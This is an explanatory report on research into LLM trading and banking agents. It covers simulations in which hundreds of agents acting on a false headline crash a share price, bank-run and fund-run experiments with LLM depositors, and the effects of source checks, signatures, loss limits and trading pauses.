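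## Simulated crashes that start from one headline

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena simulate a market with up to 800 agents that buy and sell as often as gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash did in the decision tests. They used a simulation because the real hoaxes described earlier don't show how hundreds of LLM agents would affect a price, and planting false news in a real market to find out would be illegal.

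### A market in one-second steps

The simulated market trades one share for one hour. The share's fundamental value is always $100. Every second, the price changes by

Δp = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + ε

Here ε is random noise of about one cent, and λ is the price impact of a single share. In a calm market λ is $0.0004, so net sales of 1,000 shares in one second lower the price by 40 cents. The model raises λ up to fivefold when the price has been volatile over the last 60 seconds, because liquidity thinned in 2010 as volatility rose.

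Value traders push the price back towards $100. They buy 80 shares per second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate when it is above. At $97, for example, they buy 240 shares per second.

Each agent manages 300 shares for one investor and makes a decision every 240 seconds. This interval is based on TradingAgents, a popular open-source design that took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. The agents start their cycles at different times, so they don't all decide at once. An agent that sells does so by placing one order for its whole position, as the language models nearly always did.

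The main simulations use the rates at which each model bought or sold in the decision tests, instead of calling a language model. They estimate the rates for situations between those tested. Suppose a model never sold a new position but sold in 90 percent of cases when it was down 3 percent. An agent down 1.5 percent would sell with a probability of 45 percent.

One of three shocks begins after ten minutes:

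| Shock | What happens | Largest fall without agents |
|---|---|---|
| False headline | Agents read that the SEC is investigating the company | 0.1% |
| Sell program | Someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% |
| Outside crash | Someone sells 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% |

Each agent sees the headline with a probability of 14/15, the share of reviewed academic designs that read news. Wang and Saxena ran each main setting 50 times with different random noise. They call a fall to at least 5 percent below the fundamental value a flash crash, and a fall to at least 10 percent below it a severe crash. Their definition doesn't require the price to recover, but the value traders make a recovery almost certain.

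### How many agents it takes

With 100 DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a flash crash in 2 percent of runs. The rate was 30 percent with 150 agents, 92 percent with 200, and 100 percent with 300 or more. The rates for the other two models were within 8 percentage points of these. Luna had sold in only 77 percent of the headline tests, but prices were rising in some of those tests, so its agents probably sold more often in a falling market.

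In a typical run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stays at $100 for four minutes after the headline, until the first orders arrive. It then drops to about $91 and recovers within minutes. The agents sell 63 percent of their investors' shares for at least 5 percent less than the shares are worth. On average, the investors lose 5.2 percent compared with keeping their shares, or $1,560 on a $30,000 position. With 800 agents, the average loss is 10.5 percent.

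Real hoaxes had similar effects when the model treated them as true. After the Emulex press release, markets of 200 agents crashed in 92 percent of runs with any of the three models. The Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report crashed markets of 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents in every run, but had no effect on a market of Luna agents, which kept their shares.

### Why 200 agents are enough

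Wang and Saxena don't report the following calculation, but it uses only their settings. When someone sells at a steady rate, the price falls until the value traders buy shares as fast as the seller sells them. They buy 80 shares per second for each dollar of the fall, so

fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

The sell program sells 120,000 shares in 600 seconds, or 200 per second, which gives a fall of $2.50. The outside crash involves 220,000 shares in 300 seconds, or 733 per second, which gives a fall of about $9.20. Since the share is worth $100, these falls are 2.5 and about 9.2 percent, very close to the simulated 2.6 and 9.2 percent.

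Price impact, λ, doesn't appear in the formula because a higher λ amplifies the price effect of the value traders' purchases as much as that of the sales. This matches the simulations, where doubling or halving λ barely changed either fall, while halving the value traders' demand doubled both.

In response to the headline, 200 DeepSeek agents sell about 56,000 shares (200 × 300 × 14/15) over 240 seconds, or 233 per second. The formula then gives a price drop of only about $2.90, but the price fell by at least $5 in 92 percent of runs.

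| DeepSeek agents | Shares sold per second | Calculated fall | Runs with a fall of at least 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 | $1.46 | 2% |
| 150 | 175 | $2.19 | 30% |
| 200 | 233 | $2.92 | 92% |
| 300 | 350 | $4.38 | 100% |
| 400 | 467 | $5.83 | 100% |

Wang and Saxena explain that each agent sells everything in one order and that all the orders arrive within one decision cycle. This short period can't be the main reason for the crashes with 200 agents, because those agents sell only slightly faster than the sell program, which the market absorbed. The size of the orders and the rise in price impact matter more.

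The formula assumes a smooth flow of sales, but the agents sell in blocks of 300 shares. One such order lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by 60 cents when price impact has risen fivefold. If about 190 orders arrive at random moments over four minutes, some will come very close together. At the higher price impact, four orders in the same second lower the price by $2.40. Value traders reverse most of such a dip within ten seconds, but Wang and Saxena measure the lowest price of the hour.

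Several of their other tests support this explanation. When price impact stayed at its calm level, the headline never caused a crash with 200 agents but always did with 400, for which the calculated fall is already above $5. They also made the market two, five and ten times as deep and increased the number of agents in proportion. This left the calculated fall at $2.92 but made each order less important, and the crash rate dropped from 92 percent to between 0 and 24 percent.

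Splitting the orders had a similar effect. With 200 agents, 13 to 17 percent of runs crashed when each agent sold in two parts, and none did when each sold in four. With 400 or more agents, every run still crashed. Splitting also spreads the selling over a longer time, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of order size.

Some of the crashes with 200 agents may therefore be dips to just below $95 that last a few seconds. Such a dip could still trigger stop-loss orders, but it is much milder than the fall to $91 with 400 agents.

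### Starting a crash and deepening one

An agent that sells on a headline can start a crash, and one that sells because the price has fallen can deepen a crash it didn't start, even if it never sees the news. The three models differ in which of these their agents do. The table gives the average of the largest falls in each run, with 400 agents.

| Agents | False headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
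|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |

Luna's agents never traded on price changes alone, so they started crashes but didn't deepen them. DeepSeek's agents, which often sell losing positions after a sharp fall, turned the sell program into a flash crash in 32 percent of runs with 200 agents and 94 percent with 300. Gemini's agents also sold some losing positions, but they bought some dips, which softened the fall. It took 600 of them to turn the sell program into a flash crash in 58 percent of runs, and 800 to do so in 92 percent.

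In the outside crash, the first wave of agents' orders arrives near the end of the original selling and pushes the price from about $91 to $82. If all 400 agents sold within one cycle while that selling continued, they would add 500 shares per second. The formula would then give a fall of (733 + 500)/80, or $15.40, compared with the simulated 17.3 percent. The estimate is rough because some agents don't sell and large orders push the price below the calculated level.

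The same calculation explains why faster agents made the outside crash worse. If they decide every 60 seconds, they can sell the same shares in a quarter of the time, and the calculated fall is $34.20. The simulated fall was 35.9 percent. A faster model might help one owner sell before others, but the price falls further if every owner uses one.

DeepSeek's behaviour is consistent with Hansen and Lee's finding that language models rarely follow the crowd. Participants in their experiment traded only once and held no losing position. DeepSeek's sales seem to depend on its own loss as well as on the fall in price, so it may be selling to limit that loss rather than to copy other sellers.

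The results for price shocks are much less certain than those for the headline, because the decision tests produced only nine answers for each combination of price change, headline and position. Wang and Saxena resampled those answers 30 times and reran the simulations. In these reruns, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the outside crash to between 15.8 and 18.1 percent (5th to 95th percentile). But with the sell program and 800 Gemini agents, the share of runs that crashed ranged from 0 to 100 percent, so there is little evidence on how often Gemini agents would turn a small fall into a crash.

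Agents can also do damage when the news is true. Wang and Saxena simulated a case in which the share's value really did fall by 8 percent. With 400 agents, the price dropped another 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value before recovering, and the investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind people who kept their shares. Each investor may have had good reason to sell, but selling at the same time meant they all got too low a price.

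### Changing one assumption at a time

Wang and Saxena then varied the market and the agents, using DeepSeek's decisions in most tests. The columns for the headline show the share of runs with a fall of at least 5 percent, and the other two columns show the average largest fall.

| Change | Headline, 200 agents | Headline, 400 agents | Sell program, 400 agents | Outside crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
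| None | 93% | 100% | 6.6% | 17.3% |
| Half the value traders | 100% | 100% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Twice the value traders | 0% | 100% | 2.2% | 8.6% |
| Constant price impact | 0% | 100% | 4.3% | 13.4% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% | 6.6% | 17.3% |
| Positions of different sizes | 100% | 100% | 7.7% | 18.1% |
| Decision cycles of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| Mix of the three models | 92% | 100% | 4.9% | 12.8% |
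| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 7.9% | 14.1% |

The crash with 400 agents still occurs after almost every change to the simulation, but the one with 200 agents often disappears. We can therefore infer little about real markets from the exact threshold. The finding that agents deepen the outside crash is more robust. Even with twice as many value traders, 400 agents increased the fall from 4.6 to 8.6 percent.

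Varying the agents' decision cycles did the most to prevent crashes after the headline. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs, although 600 still did so in 97 percent. Real schedules probably vary much more. If 400 agents each checked the news once a day, at random times during a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, they would sell about five shares per second. By the formula above, that would lower the price by about 6 cents on average. The simulation is therefore most relevant to agents that respond to every news alert.

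Mixing the three models barely changed the headline crash, because all three sell on that headline. It reduced the outside crash because a third of the agents followed Luna and ignored the falling price.

Having agents act for five different types of investor reduced the rate of headline-triggered crashes with 200 agents from 93 to 4 percent, because those acting for buy-and-hold savers and value investors often kept their shares. But this mix can also make a market more sensitive to falling prices, because it includes momentum traders, who sell when prices fall. With the mix, 400 Luna agents turned the sell program into a flash crash in every run and deepened the outside crash to 12.7 percent, though Luna had done neither with the original instructions.

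Wang and Saxena also checked whether using stored decision rates had distorted the results. They had Luna generate each agent's decisions during the ten minutes after the headline, which took 10,003 calls. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400, the same as with the stored rates. Luna's inputs included prices that its agents' earlier sales had lowered, so the stored rates seem to capture that feedback well. The test doesn't show how Luna would behave with different instructions or tools.

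### What the simulated market leaves out

Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same company's stock, so 200 of them own $6 million of it. Wang and Saxena compare the market to that of a thinly traded stock, in which selling $12 million over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 percent. They describe the outside crash as similar in size to the one in 2010, but this refers only to the fall in price. The simulated seller sells at most $22 million of shares, while the program in 2010 sold contracts worth $4.1 billion.

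Crashing a more liquid stock takes more agents. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. That is about 1 percent of the agentic accounts Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those customers would together have to hold $45 million of the same stock. Neither Robinhood nor competing brokers have published figures that would show whether such concentrations exist. Widely held stocks are usually the most liquid, so a crowd of small investors large enough to crash one may be uncommon.

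The agents also can't set a minimum price. In the decision tests, a model could only choose to buy, sell or hold and give a number of shares. If each agent used a limit order that refused to sell below $98, their sales could not push the price below that level, and a 5 percent crash would need another cause. This restriction may matter as much as any of the assumptions Wang and Saxena varied, because ordinary brokers accept limit orders.

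No person intervenes during the simulated hour. The company doesn't deny the report, and owners don't have to approve their agents' orders. An early denial or a slow approval could prevent many sales. But people might intervene too late, because the agents' orders arrive between about four and eight minutes after the headline, and in the Emulex hoax Nasdaq didn't halt trading until 16 minutes after a news service repeated the claims.

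The treatment of buyers could bias the results in either direction. The value traders' demand grows only in proportion to the fall in price, and no new bargain hunters arrive, unlike in the United Airlines crash. At $91 the value traders buy 720 shares per second, worth about $65,000. But they know that the share is worth exactly $100, never run out of money and never withdraw. Real buyers who read about an SEC investigation can't be that certain of the share's value, and may wait.

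The agents receive no estimate of what the share is worth, so they can't tell that $91 is cheap. In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, agents did receive such an estimate, and having more LLM agents brought the price closer to the fundamental value. The two studies are compatible because LLM agents can correct prices when they have good information about value, but can also push prices away from it when they respond mainly to an alarming report or their own losses.

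### Do other simulations agree?

No other team appears to have repeated this experiment, though the closest work tests parts of the explanation. Wang and Saxena cite Apte's 2026 market stress test, *Do LLM trading agents herd?*, which found that shared prompts concentrate agents' actions. This supports Wang and Saxena's assumption that agents with the same instructions trade alike. However, concentrated actions cause a crash only if the resulting trades are large compared with the market's liquidity.

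*Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* isolates the effect of shared information. Its agents retrieve documents before they trade, and the researchers control what fraction of those documents all the agents share. The agents see identical market data, follow the same fixed risk limits and can't communicate. The study concludes that making the documents more alike leads agents to herd, though strictly speaking this is correlation caused by shared inputs rather than herding.

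*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (2026) studies imitation among traders in a simulated order-book exchange. The researchers varied the fraction of traders who herd and how strongly they herd. When both were high, liquidity came under a distinct kind of stress. To check that feedback caused this stress, the researchers compared this market with one in which traders received an equally strong herding signal that didn't respond to the market. The result persisted when they used a different herding rule and changed the period over which traders herd by a factor of 16.

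Like Wang and Saxena, that study found that trouble appears when enough traders act alike, but its traders did so through imitation instead of a shared headline. It can't confirm the figure of 200 or 300 agents, which depends on the size of the agents' orders and the depth of one particular market.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how long such stress lasts. In the model, an agent that follows the herd sells a fixed fraction, Δ, of its full position after each fall in price. If Δ is a quarter, the agent has sold everything after at most four falls in a row and can lose no more. In general, its own run of heavy losses lasts at most 1/Δ periods.

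More herding makes periods of stress longer for the market as a whole, because each round of selling makes another fall more likely. As a hypothetical example, if the chance that one bad period follows another rises from 40 to 70 percent, the average episode lengthens from 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.7 periods, to 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.3. An owner who looks only at their own agent's account could see a short loss and a successful exit, even though the agent's sales helped prolong the fall for everyone else.

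*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that markets made up only of LLM agents did not reliably produce the large price bubbles seen in experiments with people, even though the agents' strategies varied less than people's do. The agents traded a dividend-paying share, had to use limit orders, and couldn't borrow or sell shares they didn't own. The study tested whether LLM agents create a bubble on their own, not how they respond to a false report, so it doesn't contradict the finding that one headline can start a simulated crash. But it suggests that similar strategies need not destabilise a market in ordinary conditions.

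The survey *Agentic Trading* recommends treating agent-based simulations as a way to generate hypotheses, because the collective behaviour of many agents is hard to predict. Wang and Saxena's thresholds are hypotheses in this sense. To find how many agents it would take to crash a particular stock, Wang and Saxena suggest adjusting ABIDES, a more detailed exchange simulator, to match that stock's real order book.

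BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration between the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, puts LLM agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The project was still under way in June 2026. According to its outline, the researchers plan to compare LLM agents with rule-based ones, look for the causes of correlated behaviour, and examine whether the agents amplify stress.

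## Deposit withdrawals and other decisions outside trading

A false report usually leaves a company's fundamental value unchanged, but one about a bank can do more lasting harm because the withdrawals it causes can make a healthy bank fail.

### How a false rumour can come true

Banks promise to repay deposits on demand but lend most of the money out for years. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained in 1983 why this makes banks fragile. In a simplified example based on their model, 100 people each deposit $1,000. The bank keeps $20,000 in cash and lends out $80,000. The loans will bring in $88,000 next year, but if the bank sells them today, it gets only 75 percent of what it lent. Each depositor can take $1,000 now or wait a year for $1,050.

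| Depositors who withdraw today | How the bank pays them | What each of the others gets next year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | From its cash | $1,050 |
| 50 | Cash and half of its loans | $880 |
| 80 | Cash and all of its loans | Nothing |

If only the 20 people who need their money now withdraw it, everyone else does better by waiting. But once 38 have withdrawn, those who wait will get back less than $1,000, so they should withdraw too. Each depositor's best choice therefore depends on how many others they expect to withdraw.

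Each withdrawal from a bank makes the next one more sensible, because a depositor with $1,000 can withdraw all of it until the bank runs out of money, and those who stay bear the loss. When people sell shares, late sellers get a lower price, which eventually discourages selling.

A reliable denial should end an informational cascade, but it may not stop a bank run. An agent that knows the rumour is false should still withdraw its owner's money if it expects enough other depositors to leave. Their withdrawals may also make the bank's denial untrue within hours. Deposit insurance removes this reason to withdraw for the deposits it covers, because their owners get paid even if the bank fails.

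### An experiment with 30 fund investors

Investment funds can also suffer runs if they have to sell assets at a discount to pay investors who leave. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested how AI agents behave in such a fund. The European Central Bank (ECB), where one of the four researchers works, published the study as a working paper in May 2026.

The simulated fund has 50 investors. Thirty of them decide at the same time whether to redeem (take their money out) or stay, and the other 20 always stay. Redeeming pays 1, and staying pays

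2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here W is the number of other investors who redeem, and θ measures how good the fund's investments are. The 1.25 means that the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 when nobody else redeems, 1 when 20 others do, and 0.79 when all 29 do. Redeeming is better whatever the others do if θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better if θ is above 0.77. Between these values, the best choice depends on how many others redeem.

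The researchers compared two kinds of agent. One used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, and practised for 500,000 rounds. The other was the language model DeepSeek R1, which read a description of the fund and decided once. Each DeepSeek investor was a separate copy with the same instructions.

| Quality of the investments | Q-learning investors | LLM investors |
|---|---|---|
| θ below 0.5 | All redeem | All redeem |
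| θ from 0.5 to 0.77 | All redeem below about 0.56, and all stay above it | Some redeem and some stay |
| θ above 0.77 | All stay | All stay |
| θ above 0.77, with a risk of default | Still redeem up to about 0.85 | All stay |

In the version with default risk, the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return is the same as before, so the risk shouldn't change the decision of an investor who cares only about averages. The risk hardly affected the LLM investors, which calculated the average, but the Q-learning investors learned from individual payoffs.

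Suppose θ is 0.8, everyone stays, and a Q-learning investor correctly values staying at 1.6. After each round in which it stays, its new estimate is 90 percent of the old one plus 10 percent of the latest payoff. Five defaults in a row lower the estimate to 1.6 × 0.9⁵, or 0.94, which is less than the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming, so the investor redeems. Because it experiments less as training continues, it may never learn that staying would have paid better. Its redemptions also reduce what the others earn by staying. When a default returned 0.75 instead of nothing, with the same average return, the Q-learning investors no longer redeemed when θ was above 0.77.

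When θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, the LLM investors made different predictions about what the others would do. At a θ of 0.55, those that predicted the others would stay also stayed, while those that treated both choices as equally likely, or planned for the worst case, redeemed. So copies of one model with identical instructions don't always act alike, despite concerns about monoculture.

The LLM investors reasoned more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. All of them then assumed that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cutoff. In a later summary, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers write that such private estimates lead LLMs to take the same action. But in the working paper's example, with a θ of 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because they reasoned the same way from different estimates.

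Anand and colleagues didn't test a false report, but their results suggest how one might affect investors. If a hoax convinced every investor that θ was 0.45 when it was really 0.8, all agents of both kinds would presumably redeem, as they did whenever θ was below 0.5. A milder rumour suggesting a θ of 0.65 would probably split the LLM investors. The type of agent may therefore matter less when the false report is very alarming.

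A regulator who knew only that the 30 investors were "AI agents" couldn't have predicted whether they would run. But the study compares one basic learning algorithm with one language model, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learners generally panic or that LLMs generally disagree.

### Bank runs without a rumour

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven language models and found that most of them were prone to bank runs. In each simulation, 15 depositors using the same model decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank. They see their own account and the bank's finances as of the previous round, but they can't communicate. Nobody spreads a rumour, and the bank can survive if enough depositors keep their money in. It still failed in 27 of 35 simulations (77 percent).

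The researchers also simulated a company with eight lenders whose loans fall due at different times. Each lender can demand repayment or extend its loan. The table shows how often the bank or company survived in five runs.

| Model | Bank | Bank, with a depositors' coalition | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-sol | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude-Sonnet | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| GLM | 0 | 5 | 0 |
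| Qwen | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| MiniMax | 2 | 5 | 2 |

"LLM agents" is therefore also too broad a category to generalise about. Even a single model's behaviour can depend on the situation. DeepSeek agents never caused the bank to fail when they acted as depositors, but they caused the company to fail every time they acted as lenders.

One likely reason for the many failures is that these depositors decided repeatedly, so they could see early withdrawals weaken the bank and then react. The LLM investors in the ECB experiment decided only once. It also matters that each depositor stated a probability of withdrawing, which the computer used to draw the decision at random. A depositor that states 5 percent in every round has a 46 percent chance of withdrawing within 12 rounds. One Claude depositor stated 5 percent even after learning that nobody had withdrawn and that others had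 committed to stay.

This can't explain all the failures, because the average stated probability rose towards 53 percent. But Fu and colleagues also chose the bank's finances so that it would probably fail if depositors didn't coordinate, so the 77 percent is not an estimate for real banks. It also leaves little room to measure how much a false rumour would add. Planting a false rumour among the DeepSeek depositors, whose bank always survived without one, would be a more informative test.

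In the coalition version, depositors could join a group whose members had to give notice before withdrawing. The bank failed in only 26 percent of runs. When the bank offered depositors money to stay instead, it failed in 46 percent, partly because the promised payments added to its debts. Coalitions helped when many depositors joined early, so a coalition formed after a hoax had already set off mass withdrawals might come too late.

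### Rumours about real banks

Most evidence on how people react to AI-generated rumours about their bank comes from what they say they would do. The research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed such content to bank customers in a survey of 500 UK residents. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6 percent said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2 percent somewhat likely. The researchers projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw £3.3 million in total, based on an average balance of £8,267.

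They also estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million. According to Newsmax's *AI Content Raises Risks of More Bank Runs* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, they calculated this from average deposits, advertising prices and the expected audience, not from actual withdrawals. About 120 people would have to empty an average account to move that much. The estimate seems much too high, because survey respondents are asked to look at the post, while most people scroll past adverts. Respondents can also say they would move their money without having to do it.

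Other researchers have used language models in place of human depositors. *Bank Run, Interrupted* describes a simulated survey in which LLMs with different demographic profiles read a viral post about a bank panic. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) simulated depositors at three banks during the US banking crisis of March 2023. 81.3 percent of uninsured depositors withdrew, but so did 34.5 percent of insured ones, who had much less reason to. The researchers scripted part of the banks' decline, so the simulation can't show that rumours alone would have caused the runs. Like TwinMarket's agents, the models in both studies were meant to imitate people rather than manage an owner's money.

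Real deposit withdrawals can be extremely fast. Rajan and Ruaño report that customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew 24.3 percent of its deposits on 9 March 2023, the day before regulators closed it. They also cite Cipriani and colleagues, who found run-like withdrawals at 22 banks that month using payments data. A small number of large depositors drove these runs, and the banks tended to have weak finances. Cookson and colleagues, whom they also cite, concluded that Twitter activity fuelled the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

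But the fears about these banks had a real basis, since higher interest rates had reduced the value of their long-term assets. The crisis shows how fast depositors can leave a weak bank, but it doesn't show that an invented rumour could bring down a sound one. If a few large depositors drive most runs, an agent that manages a big company's cash may affect a run more than thousands of agents with small personal accounts.

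False rumours can also circulate without a reported run. In 2026 a fake notice that Nigeria's Access Bank was shutting down spread on social media and WhatsApp. Ekeghe (2026) reports the bank's denial in *Access Bank Debunks Fake Shutdown Notice* but mentions no unusual withdrawals.

### Agents that move cash, set prices or shop

An agent can join a bank run only if it can move its owner's money. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the brokerage Charles Schwab said in October 2026 that they don't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts and move money. Wells Fargo allows such agents at the customer's own risk. Schwab reported blocking only 10 to 20 attempts a week to move clients' money, so agents could hardly have caused a run there even without the block. Customers can still ask an agent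 for advice and then make the transfer themselves.

The banks also worry about losing cheap deposits even without a panic. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports a warning from the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that AI assistants could automatically move customers' cash from accounts paying about 0.1 percent to ones paying 3.3 to 5 percent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3 percent on them would cost about $47 billion a year. The warning is a projection and doesn't involve false information, but an agent with standing permission to seek better rates could presumably also move the money within minutes of reading a false report about the bank.

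The experiments on pricing agents concern collusion. Anand and colleagues cite Calvano et al. (2020), in which Q-learning programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and Fish et al. (2024), which found similar behaviour in LLMs. Coordination benefited those programs but harmed the Q-learning investors in the fund. Neither result shows how pricing agents would react to a false signal. A fake report of a shortage might lead many of them to raise prices at once, but this is conjecture.

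The same is true of shopping agents. The AI assistants mentioned earlier recommended a wristband that didn't exist, but recommending a product is different from buying it. A false rumour of a shortage could in principle cause something like a bank run, because each purchase leaves less for everyone else and gives them a reason to hurry. A false rumour that a product is bad lacks this feedback, since one shopper's refusal to buy doesn't make the product worse for the next.

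Another of Fu and colleagues' simulations suggests that this difference matters. Fifteen LLM investors could each pledge money to a project that needed 14 pledges to start. If the project didn't start, investors got their money back, so one investor's hesitation didn't wipe out what the others had put in. Without any coalition or payment, the project went ahead in 77 percent of runs, whereas the bank survived in 23 percent.

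## Source checks, trading limits, pauses and supervision

A false report can cause a crash only if agents accept it, their software sends the orders, and the exchange keeps trading open while the price falls. Owners, brokers and exchanges can step in at each of these points. Wang and Saxena tested four such controls in their simulated market.

With source corroboration, an agent acts on the headline only if a second source confirms it. Hard limits stop an agent from holding more than 300 shares, and from trading at all once it has lost 3 percent of a full position. Ordinary software enforces these limits outside the language model. An order freeze blocks agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall in price. The fourth control is Limit Up-Limit Down, the rule under which US exchanges pause trading in a single stock.

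The table shows the average largest fall in price with 400 agents that decide as deepseek-v4-flash did. In the sell program and the outside crash, someone else sells heavily and there is no false news.

| Control | False headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Source corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
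| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits and order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

### What a second source can confirm

Source corroboration works perfectly against the headline in this table because Wang and Saxena assumed that no second source would confirm it. The result shows what a flawless check could achieve, but not how often a real one would catch a hoax. It also shows that checking news does not stop agents from selling because the price is falling.

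Wang and Saxena then made the check fail for some agents. When it failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, the headline crashed the market in 80 to 100 percent of runs. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88 percent of runs. In both cases about 200 agents could still act on the headline, and 200 agents without any check crashed the market in 92 percent of runs. The number of unprotected agents therefore matters more than their share, so a check that three quarters of owners use may achieve little if the remaining quarter is large enough.

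Checking a report against a second source can fail because the second source copied the first, as when Reuters repeated CNBC's false tariff claim. A better check would trace each report to its origin and count origins instead of outlets, so two articles that cite the same post would count as one source. It would give no weight to an article that names no source.

This stricter check costs more when the news is true. An exclusive report has only one origin at first, and other journalists may need hours to confirm it. An agent that waits will usually sell at a lower price than one that acted immediately. Waiting costs less if hundreds of other agents sell at once, because the price may then fall too far and partly recover.

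### Why the text isn't enough

A program that reads each report and blocks the ones that look false would be cheaper, but Wang and Saxena argue in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that no such program can separate an invented report of a chief executive's arrest from a genuine one of the same form. If a hoaxer writes exactly what a news agency would write about a real arrest, a filter that reads only the text has to block both reports or let both through.

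Most hoaxes differ from true reports in some way, so a filter may catch some of them, but it will also block true reports. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 alarming reports in a year, of which 10 are false. If a filter catches 8 of the false reports and blocks 5 percent of the 990 true ones, about 50 of the roughly 58 reports it blocks are true. A hoaxer can also reword a story until it passes, while a news agency has no reason to write its true stories with the filter in mind.

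Wang and Saxena want researchers to report how often attacks succeed when the defence blocks a fixed share of true reports (the false-positive rate). Otherwise, a filter that blocks all news would look like a perfect defence.

Text can still reveal that a report is false when it contradicts known facts, as the 97-cent share price in the old United Airlines article did. But a careful hoaxer will avoid such mistakes. Some ways of organizing teams of agents also weaken false claims before they reach the trader, though they may weaken true ones too.

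### Signed statements and official filings

Provenance is a record of where a report came from and whether anyone has changed it. A digital signature is one way to establish provenance. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. The check fails if a single word or the date has changed.

Signatures could have exposed four of the six false reports described earlier. The Emulex press release would have had no valid company signature, and the fake Eli Lilly account couldn't have signed for the real company. A signed publication date would have shown that the United story was from 2002. The hackers who took over the Associated Press's Twitter account couldn't have signed their post unless they had also stolen the agency's key. By contrast, Wang and Saxena note that all four hoaxes they tested would probably have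 passed a check of the source's name alone, since they came through a hacked news account, accounts with verification marks and a press-release service.

Signatures help much less when news comes from someone other than its subject. Nobody would expect a passer-by to sign a picture of smoke near the Pentagon, and the tariff claim misquoted an official who had issued no written statement. In those cases, an independent source such as the local fire department or a recording of the interview was more useful. A signature also can't show that a statement is true, because a company can sign false accounts.

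Official filings are also slow. US companies must tell the SEC when a chief executive leaves, but generally have four business days to do so. An agent that waits for the filing before selling would avoid trading on a forged resignation but could react to a real one days late.

Wang and Saxena recommend labelling every item with its origin, time and authentication, and preferring official feeds to social media. They also suggest stricter confirmation outside normal trading hours, when few orders are waiting and a small sale can move the price sharply. If only one source supports an alarming claim, the software should alert the owner instead of trading on it.

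### Limiting what one claim can move

An owner can also assume that some false reports will get through, and limit the damage they do. The hard limits in the simulation use the broker's record of prices and positions, so a headline can't change the limits even if the language model treats it as true.

With 400 agents, these limits reduced the average fall after the headline from 9.6 to 3.6 percent. The first agents to decide sell near $100. Once the price falls to about $97, the others have lost 3 percent and can no longer trade, so the selling stops. The limit takes effect too late to stop the first sellers, and 6 percent of runs still ended in a crash.

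The cap of 300 shares equals each agent's starting position, so it prevents all purchases until the agent has sold some shares. Such a cap could stop agents from buying on false good news, as in the tariff case, but it would also stop ordinary trading. When Wang and Saxena raised the cap to 600 shares, Gemini's agents traded as much in a calm hour as they did without controls. The higher cap changed the largest falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, which suggests that the loss limit accounted for most of the controls' effect on those falls.

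Neither limit caps how much an agent may sell in response to one unconfirmed claim. Suppose each of the 400 agents could sell only a tenth of its shares until a second source confirmed the headline. They would sell about 47 shares per second instead of 467, and the formula from the previous simulations gives a price fall of about 58 cents instead of $5.83. The cap would have to apply to the claim as a whole, because an agent that could sell a tenth in every decision cycle would soon have sold most of its position. If the news were true, the owner could not sell the other nine tenths until confirmation arrived.

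Wang and Saxena propose related rules, such as requiring a second approval for large or urgent orders and limiting any new position to 2 percent of the portfolio. They didn't test these rules in the simulation.

### Halting an agent or selling its shares

A loss limit can halt an agent without selling its shares, as the hard limit in the table does, or it can sell the shares, as a stop-loss order does. The choice matters a great deal when many agents have the same limit.

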